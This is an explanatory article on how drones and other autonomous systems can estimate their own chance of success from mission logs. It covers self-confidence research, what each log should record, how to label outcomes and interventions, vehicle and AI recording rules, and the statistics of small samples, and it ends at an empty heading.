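# How autonomous systems can estimate their own capability from records of past missions

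## What it means for a machine to estimate its own capability

In capability self-assessment, a robot, drone or other autonomous system estimates how likely it is to complete a task to a required standard. The estimate may be based on simulation, the designers' knowledge or records of earlier missions. Engineers have worked on the problem since at least the mid-2010s under several names, including machine self-confidence, competency awareness and proficiency self-assessment. Much of the demand comes from people who must supervise machines they did not build. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the Raven, a small reconnaissance drone, and operators with so little training may not know what such an aircraft can do in bad weather.

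Suppose an inspection drone has logs from 200 missions. A mission log is the time-stamped record of one mission's conditions, sensor data, decisions, faults, human interventions and outcome. An intervention is a moment when a human takes over, corrects or aborts the mission. The drone succeeded in 188 of its 190 missions in light wind and 6 of its 10 in strong wind. An operator now wants to fly it in strong wind, and its software must report a probability of success.

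The system succeeded on 194 of 200 flights, or 97%. In strong wind it succeeded on 60%, but that figure comes from only ten flights. The 97% correctly summarizes the past but would badly mislead this operator, because 95% of the flights behind it took place in different weather. The operator needs a capability estimate, which is the system's stated probability of meeting a given standard on a given task in given conditions.

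### Capable of what, and where

The claim "the drone is reliable" can be judged true or false only once it specifies a goal and the conditions. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich) defines proficiency relative to a goal, a system configuration (sensors, actuators, computing resources) and an environment. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit standard for success, which a human evaluator has to supply. Suppose the inspection drone succeeds if it finishes within 20 minutes without damage. If the operator cuts the limit to 15 minutes, some of the 194 successes become failures, even though the flights are the same.

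Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two statements about a delivery drone. The loose one is that the drone can fly long distances with heavy packages in rough weather. The useful one is that it can fly up to 5 miles with a 2 kg payload, at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots. Operating conditions are features of the environment, the task or the machine that affect success, such as wind speed, payload and software version.

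Gautam and colleagues propose four prepositions to mark how far a claim of proficiency reaches. The last column applies them to the inspection drone.

| Proficient… | Goals | System configurations | Environments | Inspection drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | one | one | one | Photographs a structure in light wind with its standard equipment |
| within | one | several | several | Takes the same photographs in light or strong wind, with a fresh or a worn battery |
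| across | several | one | one | Takes photographs and thermal scans, in light wind with its standard equipment |
| over | several | several | several | Does both jobs in all of these winds and battery states |

They concede that the choice of words is somewhat arbitrary, and the scheme has no name for some combinations, such as several goals in several environments with one unchanged machine. It is useful because it shows when one claim has been replaced by another. The drone's logs are good evidence that it is proficient *at* inspection in light wind. Sending it into strong wind assumes that it is proficient *within* a range of winds, and the only evidence for that is ten flights.

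The wider claims also require more testing to support. Gautam and colleagues count six configurations to test for a robot with three known ways of failing. If the faults can occur in any combination, there are eight configurations, including the one with no faults, and each would need testing in each kind of weather.

### Flying better and estimating better

Engineers can use mission logs to retune the flight controller so that the drone flies better, for example by studying the four strong-wind failures. They can also leave the controller unchanged and use the logs to improve the drone's estimate of how well it flies. That estimate can be accurate even if the drone flies rather badly, as when it reports a 60% chance of success and then succeeds on six missions out of ten.

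Israelsen and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and most research on machine metacognition, meaning software that monitors its own reasoning. Such software usually adjusts its behaviour on the spot to perform better. It never has to produce an accurate figure for a person to read, because a rough internal signal is enough to guide the adjustment. The two uses affect each other, though, because once the engineers retune the controller, the ten strong-wind logs no longer exactly match the machine's behaviour.

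Self-assessment can happen before, during or after a mission. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated all three on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a seven-step dance as the task. Before the dance, an instructor asked for the probability of success and the robot answered 0.9, a value its programmers had set. Halfway through, the instructor paused the robot, and it correctly named the current, previous and next steps. Afterwards it gave the probability as 0.91667. A running average gives this value if the initial 0.9 counts as five earlier dances, because one more success turns 4.5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6.

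The middle stage was the least developed. The robot could report where it was in the dance, but its probability of success still referred to the whole routine, including the steps it had already finished. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) goes further with an algorithm that decides during the mission when a new assessment is needed, using a quick statistical test that compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted. For the inspection drone, a gust that pushes it much further off course than its model predicts might trigger a new assessment.

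Frasca and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in their demonstration. The robot keeps a success probability for each action regardless of its surroundings, even though clutter can make the same action much harder. If the inspection drone kept its records this way, it would report a 97% chance of success in any wind. If it then flew four more times in strong wind and failed each time, the estimate would fall only to 95%.

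Three terms describe what is wrong with such an estimate. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that missions rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time. A drone that assigns 97% to every mission is perfectly calibrated over its own 200 flights. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank missions that will succeed above missions that will fail, and the drone has none because it gives every mission the same number. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of conditions in the logs and the mix the system now encounters. If the drone moves to a coast where half the flights are in strong wind, and its success rate in each wind condition stays the same, about 79% of missions will succeed but the software will still report 97%. Good calibration on old missions is therefore weak evidence that an estimate will be reliable on the next one, unless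 the logs also have good *coverage*, meaning that they represent the next mission's conditions well.

### Where the idea came from

Israelsen and colleagues credit the term "machine self-confidence" to Hutchins and colleagues, whose 2015 system displayed indicators to warn users of gaps in a machine's perception and decision-making. Designers set the indicator values by hand, and *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that experts therefore had to assign a value in advance for every scenario the machine might meet. Also in 2015, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on the subject. The papers listed under AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* cover topics from robots that pick parts out of bins to adaptive flight control.

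Later researchers tried to have the machine compute the values itself. Sweet and colleagues combined the probability of success with a measure of how much that probability would change if the uncertain data behind it changed. Kuter and Miller had the machine's confidence rise with the number of fallbacks in its plan. By the time *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* appeared in 2018, "self-confidence" had a settled definition: a system's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

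In May 2018 the US Office of Naval Research backed a five-year, $7.5 million project at Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018), the roboticist Aaron Steinfeld said robots were poorly equipped to predict how well they would do a task, or even to tell afterwards whether they had done it well. The project's plan included a database of robots' self-assessments and proficiency. *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense* (Aguirre, 2018) describes the aim of predicting future performance from past performance. Navy funding supported both the work on the four prepositions and the work with the dancing Nao robot.

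The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in January 2019. The programme, now complete, addressed a problem described in DARPA's *CAML*: learning systems can do well in situations similar to their training but cannot report how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. Zhou did not say which car to take, but the example is an argument for reporting both a success rate and the amount of experience behind it.

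### Five sources of confidence

The most developed scheme from this line of work is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which Israelsen and colleagues built for machines that plan with a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model consisting of possible states, available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Their running example is a self-driving doughnut truck that must reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. The framework splits the machine's confidence into five factors, each of which can fail separately.

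*Alignment with user intent* concerns whether the machine has translated its instructions into the right task. *Model and data validity* concerns whether its model of the world matches what it observes. The natural test of validity is to calculate how probable the states, actions and rewards recorded in mission logs are under that model. Gautam and colleagues describe how a log can help distinguish a faulty model from a misunderstood task. If the recorded movements differ markedly from the predicted ones, the model is wrong. If they match but missions keep failing, the machine is probably pursuing rewards that do not represent what its user wants.

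*Solver quality* concerns the planning algorithm, which rarely has time to find the best possible plan. Israelsen and colleagues score it by comparing the spread of rewards it earns with that of a trusted planner, and a score of 1.0 means the two are equally good. A planner that looked ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a road map with 13 intersections, but one with the same search depth scored only 0.43 on a map with 45. The score on the small map was therefore a poor guide to the score on the large one, although other settings also differed between the tests, so the drop can't be attributed to map size alone.

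*Expected outcome assessment* allows for the task itself being hard. The software simulates the mission many times and measures how far the results exceed or fall short of the evaluator's standard. Two drones may both be likely to beat a 20-minute limit, but if one typically finishes in 12 minutes and the other in 19, an engineer would have more confidence in the first. Machine self-confidence in this sense is therefore broader than a probability of success.

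The fifth factor, *historical performance and experience*, matters most for a system with a store of mission logs. Solver quality and outcome assessment both largely assume that the machine's model is correct, so an error in the model can make both wrong. History draws on real attempts, which test the model and the plan together. It can also include facts that the designers never modelled. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to give up chases early, or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The truck's model contains neither habit, but the truck might learn of them while delivering other goods, or from another company's truck. Similarly, the inspection drone could draw on its own survey flights in strong wind, or on inspections by a sister aircraft. How much this experience should count depends on how similar the tasks and machines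 are, and the framework does not specify how similar they must be.

Israelsen and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the history score. They work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail, and people who saw both of those scores made better decisions about which deliveries to authorise. For history they offer suggestions, such as a learned model that predicts this factor from the others. Their examples show a difficulty that any single history score would have to overcome. The score falls both when the truck has never attempted a delivery and when it has attempted one and done badly. Zhou's pair of numbers distinguishes these cases, which an operator would want to treat differently, perhaps with a cautious trial run in the first and a repair in the second.

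Every method follows the same steps from log to decision. The drone records each mission and its conditions, and a person or a fixed rule determines whether the outcome met the standard. The software estimates the chance of success in conditions like those of the next mission and checks whether the logs cover such conditions. Engineers compare its earlier estimates with the actual outcomes, since DARPA asked its contractors to measure prediction accuracy, among other things. Using this comparison and the new estimate, the operator can send the drone into the strong wind, keep a pilot on the controls or wait for a calmer day. The next flight is then added to the records as the 201st log.

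## What to record on each mission and how to label the outcome

An engineer can compare the inspection drone's flights in strong and light wind only because someone recorded the wind speed on each flight. Nobody can measure the wind on last year's flights now, so a log has to include more than the current estimate needs. It also has to include each mission's outcome, and the figure of six successes in ten depends on what counted as a success.

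### The record of one flight

Suppose that on the 201st flight, the operator sends the drone into strong wind to photograph a mast. The record might look like the one below, where the performance standard is the result that counts as success.

| Item | Entry for flight 201 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Drone A, 14 October 2026, all times in UTC |
| Task and performance standard | Photograph four sides of a 60 m mast; finish within 20 minutes without damage |
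| Forecast, saved at 09:52:10 | 60% chance of success, from 6 successes in 10 earlier strong-wind flights |
| Decision | Operator accepted the mission and kept a pilot on standby |
| Versions | Flight software 4.2; estimating software 1.3; battery 7 after 212 charges; propellers new at flight 180 |
| Operating conditions | Forecast wind 9 m/s; measured average 11 m/s, gusts to 15 m/s; 9°C, dry, daylight; 0.4 kg camera |
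| States and actions | Position, speed, tilt, battery charge and motor commands ten times a second; result of each step in the plan |
| Assumption checks | Satellite position accurate to 2 m: held. Drift under 1 m: broken at 10:07:31 |
| Faults | Motor 3 too hot from 10:08:02 to 10:09:40 |
| Near misses | 1.4 m from the mast at 10:07:33; planned distance 4 m |
| Interventions | Pilot took control unasked at 10:07:35, backed away from the mast and returned control at 10:08:20 |
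| Measured outcome | Take-off 10:00:00, landing 10:18:40; four sides photographed; technician found no damage |
| Labels | Mission: success. Drone without help: unknown. Labelling rule 2, applied 14 October |

The wind entry gives speeds rather than a word like "strong", so if engineers later suspect that trouble starts at 12 m/s, they can regroup the old flights and check. The entry also separates the forecast wind from the measured wind, because the software has only the forecast before departure. Here the forecast was 2 m/s too low. If engineers tested the estimate on measured wind alone, it would seem more accurate than it is, because the software won't have that measurement when the operator needs an answer.

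Version numbers let engineers find the logs that an update has made out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines a similar identification number that the manufacturer assigns to the software relevant to that approval. Estimating success requires more detailed version records, since an update irrelevant to approval can still change how often missions succeed.

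States and actions show how the flight went from moment to moment, and some systems can also record the plan behind them. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone agent in which a large language model turns a written command into a complete plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and calls the model again only if a step fails. For a command to take off to 5 metres and move forward 3 metres, the log contains the model's written reasoning, the two planned steps, the result of each and the drone's final state. An engineer can use this log to work out whether a mission failed because the plan was bad or because the drone executed a good plan badly. The agent has flown only in simulation, where keeping a complete log is much easier.

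Assumption checks record whether the conditions that the drone's software relies on held. Uysal and colleagues' agent, for example, marks whether each distance measurement is valid, so that the planner can avoid acting on objects whose position is uncertain. Engineers can also use such checks to predict trouble. On flight 201, the drift check failed two seconds before the near miss.

The Commission's regulation distinguishes a fault, an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, from a failure, in which a component or system stops behaving as intended. The hot motor on flight 201 was a fault without a failure. Faults and near misses usually outnumber crashes, so engineers can study them while failures are still few, and experts can rate how serious each one would be in harsher conditions. A bare success label would not show that flight 201 came within 3 metres of the mast.

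The software has to save its forecast for each flight before departure and never overwrite it. Once engineers have updated the estimator with a flight's result, any probability it gives for that flight partly reflects the result and can't be used to test calibration. The software should also record how many past flights the forecast was based on.

The log should also include aborted and refused missions. Suppose the drone aborted two of the four strong-wind flights that failed, and the software saved a log only after a normal landing. The records would then show six successes in eight flights, or 75% instead of 60%. Refused missions have no result to count, but their conditions and forecasts show what kinds of missions the operator turned down. If the operator received 30 requests to fly in strong wind and accepted the ten with the weakest gusts, the 60% success rate applies only to the easiest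 third of the requests.

### Storage, clocks and fleets

Continuously recorded video takes up far more storage than numeric data. If the drone saves 50 numbers ten times a second, at four bytes each, a 20-minute flight takes up 2.4 megabytes and 200 flights take up less than half a gigabyte. Video at 10 megabits a second takes up 1.5 gigabytes per flight. An operator can therefore keep the numbers from every flight and the video only from notable moments. The recorder holds the last minute or so of video, continually overwriting older footage, and saves that minute when a trigger fires.

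The choice of trigger determines which events are recorded. Chen and Hynd (2025), who advised the British government on recorders for automated vehicles in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that a conventional crash recorder in a car typically saves data only when an impact is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be recorded at all. A trigger can also be too sensitive. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarizes a paper in which associations of carmakers and parts suppliers object to sudden deceleration as a trigger because they consider it an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for a recorder that must store detailed data for several months. The associations have a financial interest in objecting, since their members would have to build and pay for the recorders,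 but the storage problem is real.

Saving only events causes a more basic problem for a capability estimate, because it discards the uneventful flights. If the inspection drone had logged only its failures, the records would show two in light wind and four in strong wind, but not that the two came from 190 flights and the four from ten. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which UN rules require for automated vehicles, combines both methods. Chen and Hynd describe short time-stamped entries for events such as the driving system requesting a human takeover or detecting a severe fault, with much more detailed data around a trigger such as a collision.

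A drone can store its log on board or transmit it. Onboard storage keeps full detail, but the operator loses the log if the drone sinks or burns. A radio link carries less and tends to fail in the places where drones get into trouble, such as behind a large steel structure. A sensible compromise is to transmit the forecast and conditions before take-off, send short entries during the flight and download the rest after landing. If the drone disappears, the operator still has a record of the unfinished flight.

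These pieces are useful together only if the devices that record them keep the same time. On flight 201, the drone began to drift at 10:07:31 and the pilot took over at 10:07:35. If the pilot's ground station ran five seconds slow, the log would put the takeover at 10:07:30, one second before the drift, and an investigator might blame the pilot for the drift. Setting every device to satellite time before take-off prevents most such errors. Each device should also log how far off its clock was at landing, so that engineers can correct any remaining errors.

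The people who keep a log may have reasons to change it. Chen and Hynd explain that if a recorder shows that the automated system was driving at the time of an incident, liability falls on the manufacturer or, in Great Britain, on the company that holds the vehicle's self-driving authorisation, rather than on the person on board. They list protection against tampering among the expected requirements for DSSAD, along with rules on how long to keep data and who may retrieve it. A common way to detect tampering is to compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record and store it in the next one. If someone alters the record of flight 150, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored with flight 151, so they would have to rewrite every later record to hide the change. An outside party that holds the latest fingerprint can detect even that. The technique doesn't correct readings that were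 wrong when they were recorded, such as those from a badly placed wind sensor.

Operators with several drones can pool their logs to get more data, but the pooled success rate can be wrong for each drone. Suppose one drone has succeeded on 6 of 10 flights in strong wind, and a sister aircraft with more powerful motors has succeeded on 36 of 40. The pooled rate is 84%, which is too high for the first drone, at 60%, and too low for the sister, at 90%. Engineers can notice the difference only if each record identifies the machine and its versions. Operators also have to measure conditions the same way for every drone, since a sensor on the ground will usually measure less wind than one at the top of a mast.

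### What counts as a success

The drone's record of 194 successes uses binary labels. These are easy to count and convert into a probability, but a flight that photographs three of the mast's four sides gets the same label as a crash. A graded label would give that flight 75%. Averages of grades are harder to interpret, though, because an average of 75% can mean that every flight does three-quarters of the job, or that three flights in four do all of it and the fourth achieves nothing.

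Time-based labels record how long the drone took, such as 18 minutes and 40 seconds for flight 201. It is best to save this time and have software derive the binary label from it, so that the operator can change the time limit and still use the old flights. If the drone aborts a flight after 12 minutes, we know only that finishing would have taken longer than that. Entering 12 minutes would make the drone look faster than it is, and deleting the flight would remove a case that was probably slow. Statisticians call such a value censored and have methods that treat it as a lower bound.

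Safety software complicates all of these labels. In Uysal and colleagues' agent, a separate layer checks every movement before the drone makes it. If a movement would take the drone outside its permitted area, the layer cancels it, and the mission may fail as a result. The safety layer has worked correctly even though the drone hasn't completed its task, so the record needs separate labels for safe behaviour and task completion. If the requested altitude is too high, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted height and the flight continues. The log then needs the original command as well as the altered one, because the altered command alone would show a complete success even though the drone never flew at the requested height.

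### When a person takes over

Flight 201 met its standard, but the pilot may have prevented a crash or may have interrupted a drone that was about to correct itself. If a pilot will also stand by on future flights, the operator can count the mission as a success, because the estimate covers the drone and the pilot together. An operator who plans to fly without a pilot needs to know what the drone would have done alone, which is unknown for this flight.

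If two of the six earlier successes in strong wind had also involved a takeover, the drone's unaided success rate would depend on how engineers count those two flights.

| Treatment of the two flights | Unaided success rate in strong wind |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Leave them out | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Pilots step in when a flight is going badly, so leaving out the flights they took over probably removes more than their share of failures. Counting every takeover as a failure is cautious, but it lets a nervous pilot lower the drone's estimate and gives a company that wants good figures a reason to discourage pilots from stepping in. It is better for engineers to record the result as unknown and report a range of 40% to 60%.

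They can sometimes narrow the range by replaying the flight in a simulator without the pilot. On flight 201, though, the drone had just drifted much further than its model predicted, so a simulator built on the same model would probably understate the danger too.

The log should also describe what the person did and who initiated the intervention. A drone that requests help in good time has recognized a limit, but a rescue it didn't request doesn't show that it recognized one. Some interventions are minor. Under the Commission's regulation, a remote operator of a driverless vehicle may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the stationary vehicle, change its route or request a safe stop, but may not drive it. If the log recorded all of these only as "interventions", nobody could tell a routine confirmation from an emergency.

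### How labelling errors raise the estimate

Software can reliably label whether a flight took less than 20 minutes, but damage is harder to label. If a gust pushes the drone against the mast hard enough to crack a propeller guard but too lightly to register on the impact sensor, an automatic rule will label the flight a success. Rules that rely on the machine's own report of each step can also miss failures, and Uysal and colleagues note that an undetected failure in one step of a longer mission can spread until the whole mission fails.

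If the rule misses one of the drone's four strong-wind failures, the apparent success rate rises from 60% to 70%. If it misses two, the rate rises to 80%. More generally, let *s* be the true success rate and *m* the share of failures that the rule labels as successes. Then

apparent success rate = *s* + *m*(1 − *s*).

With *m* at 25%, the apparent success rate in strong wind is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. In light wind, where the true rate is 98.9%, the same rule gives 99.2%. The rule adds ten percentage points in strong wind but only about 0.3 in light wind, so a labelling rule that looks nearly perfect on easy missions can badly inflate the estimate for hard ones. Strong wind may also increase *m*, for example if constant shaking hides a light impact.

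Labelling rules can also mark good flights as failures, which lowers the estimate. Those errors are more likely to be found, because people usually investigate reported failures but rarely re-examine successes. A person should therefore check some of the successes. With one mislabelled flight, the drone has 188 apparent successes in light wind and seven in strong wind. Checking all seven would be better than choosing flights at random, because a random sample of 20 from the 195 would include, on average, fewer than one from strong wind. A technician may also find a crack a week after landing, so the log should keep the original label, the corrected one and the date of the change.

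### What law and standards require

Most detailed recording rules cover road vehicles and are meant to help authorities monitor safety and investigate accidents. The inspection drone's operator can adopt some of these rules but would have to add others.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). Countries still have to bring it into their own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country can decline if it gives written notice of the reason. A parallel UN Regulation, numbered 185 in draft and not yet in force, is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. Unless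 more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts require a recorder in the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* says it should log when the driving system switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions its designers intended, and how the system falls back to a safer state. The recorder also saves the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a collision or similar trigger. The guidance has since moved into an annex of the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The working group behind it saw the recorder mainly as a way to monitor overall safety and establish when the automated system was in control. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the group also accepted other uses of the data, including in liability cases.

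UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles' performance continuously after sale. They must also tell authorities about "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative said at a UN session in March that the new rules rely more on companies' safety management, safety arguments and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

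Some recording and reporting rules already apply. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and in May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should also report critical incidents under it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that approval authorities would have 14 days to upload the information to a shared database. The European Commission's 2022 regulation distinguishes the in-service safety data that manufacturers collect from the data they report to authorities. In the United States, NHTSA proposes in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) to extend an existing incident-reporting programme, with changes.

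Incident reports alone cannot give a success rate, because they record failures but not the number of trips. The DSSAD's on and off entries help by showing how long the system was driving. But recording detailed data only around triggers would leave out much of the information an estimator needs about ordinary trips, such as whether there was rain or glare. The published lists of DSSAD contents also don't include a forecast of success made before departure, so operators who want to test forecasts have to record them voluntarily.

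Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which isn't limited to vehicles, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Legislators have postponed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems that are high-risk under product safety law, they have postponed it to 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

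The Act exempts military systems and leaves most requirements for cars and unmanned aircraft to the laws on those products, so Article 12 will not directly apply to many of the systems that might estimate their own capability. Where it does apply, companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short period for estimating capability. If the inspection drone flies 100 missions in six months and 5% are in strong wind, an operator who deletes older logs would have only about five from strong wind at any time.

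IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate levels of transparency for several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A designer can use these levels to decide what each group must be able to learn from the log. For example, an investigator may need the sensor data from the seconds before a crash, while a user may need only a plain explanation of why a drone turned back.

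### Ukraine's combat data

The war in Ukraine has produced more drone data than any inspection company can. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage. In September, Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform for training battlefield AI. According to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, along with sensor data on millions of detected objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of the material comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system.

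Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays their release to protect its soldiers. British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the underlying dataset. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen of these companies to propose uses for the data. It is especially interested in drones that still work when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

Annotated frames are good for training software to recognize a tank, but they do not record mission outcomes. A frame with a labeled tank does not show whether the drone reached it, whether jamming cut the radio link a minute later, or whether a pilot had to take over. It is also impossible to tell from the number of frames how many missions they came from, and drones that went down before sending any video contribute no frames. A recognition model trained on these frames might identify 95% of tanks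 correctly while the drone carrying it completes far fewer than 95% of its missions.

To estimate mission success, Ukraine's engineers would have to link the footage to each drone's version, the weather, the jamming and the result, and include flights that returned no footage. Anonymization could make that harder if it removes the place and time of a flight, because an analyst would need both to look up the weather. Uysal and colleagues tested their simulated drone on only 108 written commands, but they describe mission records that pair each plan with what the drone detected and how the mission ended, so an engineer could calculate a success rate from them.

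## How much a count of past missions proves

The simplest way to estimate a success rate from labelled missions is to divide the number of successes by the number of missions. For the inspection drone this gives 97% overall and 60% in strong wind. Neither figure shows how far it might be from the true success rate, which is the share of missions the drone would complete if it flew a very large number in the same conditions.

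For six successes in ten strong-wind missions, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to about 88%. A drone with a true rate of 26% would complete six or more missions out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 88% would complete six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The strong-wind record could therefore come from a drone that fails nearly three missions in four, or from one that completes seven in eight.

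| Flights | Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 194 of 200 | 97% | 94% to 99% |
| Light wind | 188 of 190 | 98.9% | 96% to 99.9% |
| Strong wind | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for light and strong wind do not overlap, so ten flights are enough to show that the drone does worse in strong wind, but not how much worse. Estimating the strong-wind figure to within about ten percentage points would take about 92 flights in strong wind. If one flight in twenty is in strong wind, as in the logs so far, the drone would have to fly about 1,840 missions to get that many.

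### Updating a belief after each flight

Bayesian statistics treats the true success rate, *p*, as an unknown about which the engineers hold a belief, and each new flight changes that belief. A convenient way to express the belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to

*p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1).

The numbers *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures. If the drone then has *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the exponents add up, so the new belief is another Beta distribution with *a* + *s* in place of *a* and *b* + *f* in place of *b*. The estimated chance of success on the next flight is its average:

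(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every success rate as equally likely at the start. After six successes and four failures in strong wind, *a* becomes 7 and *b* becomes 5, so the estimate is 7/12, or 58%. Given that starting belief, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 31% and 83%. The dancing Nao robot's running average was the same calculation with *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 0.5.

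The starting belief, or prior, strongly affects the estimate when there are few flights. If the designers begin with a belief equivalent to 20 flights at 95% success (*a* = 19, *b* = 1), the strong-wind estimate rises from 58% to 83%, while the light-wind estimate rises only from 98.4% to 98.6%.

The operator can use the same belief to predict how many flights in a series will succeed, with a distribution called the Beta-binomial. For five strong-wind flights, the chance that all five succeed is 10.6%, and the chance that all five fail is 2.9%. For a drone known to succeed 58% of the time, those chances would be 6.8% and 1.3%. Both outcomes are more likely when the rate is uncertain because the true rate, whatever it is, applies to all five flights.

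### When nothing has failed yet

Suppose none of the drone's six failures was a crash, so it has flown 200 times without one. The observed crash rate is zero, but the true rate almost certainly isn't. If the drone crashes with probability *p* on each flight, it gets through *n* flights without a crash with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest crash rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

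*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. After 200 flights without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and after 60 it could be as high as about 4.9%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the drone would need 2,995 flights without a crash.

One failure makes the required record much longer. To show a failure rate below 5%, a drone needs 59 missions without a failure, 93 with one failure or 124 with two.

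Waymo's driverless taxis are a real example. The company reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a crash that killed or seriously injured anyone, which it lists as a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. Human drivers there average 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so over the same distance they would be expected to have about 1.9 and would have a 15% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the cars' true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is worse than the human average. In Los Angeles, Waymo also reports no such crashes, but over 67.1 million miles. The upper limit there is about 0.045 per million miles, compared with a human average of 0.15, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

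### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that missions are independent, that the system does not change, and that future missions come from the same mix of conditions as past ones.

Mission outcomes are not independent when missions share a cause of trouble. If the drone flew its ten strong-wind missions on two afternoons, one loose motor mount or one unusually gusty day could account for several failures. When flights come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always the same), *n* flights carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With two groups of five and *r* at 0.5, the ten flights carry only slightly more information than three independent ones.

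The choice of what to count can cause the same problem. The drone's log holds 12,000 rows of motor commands from a 20-minute flight, and counting each row as a separate success would make one flight look like overwhelming evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as one trial, rather than each sensor reading. They warn that successive decisions can still depend on one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation. Missions of very different lengths also need a different measure, such as miles or survival curves by distance.

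The system changes whenever engineers update its software, a battery ages, or a propeller wears. The mix of conditions changes when the drone moves to a windier site.

The reliability researcher Strigini (2025) says in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that such assumptions are normally wrong but the calculation is still useful, because it shows the most that a record could prove if everything stayed the same. If 200 flights cannot support a claim under those ideal conditions, they cannot support it in a real deployment either.

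### How far a car must drive to prove itself

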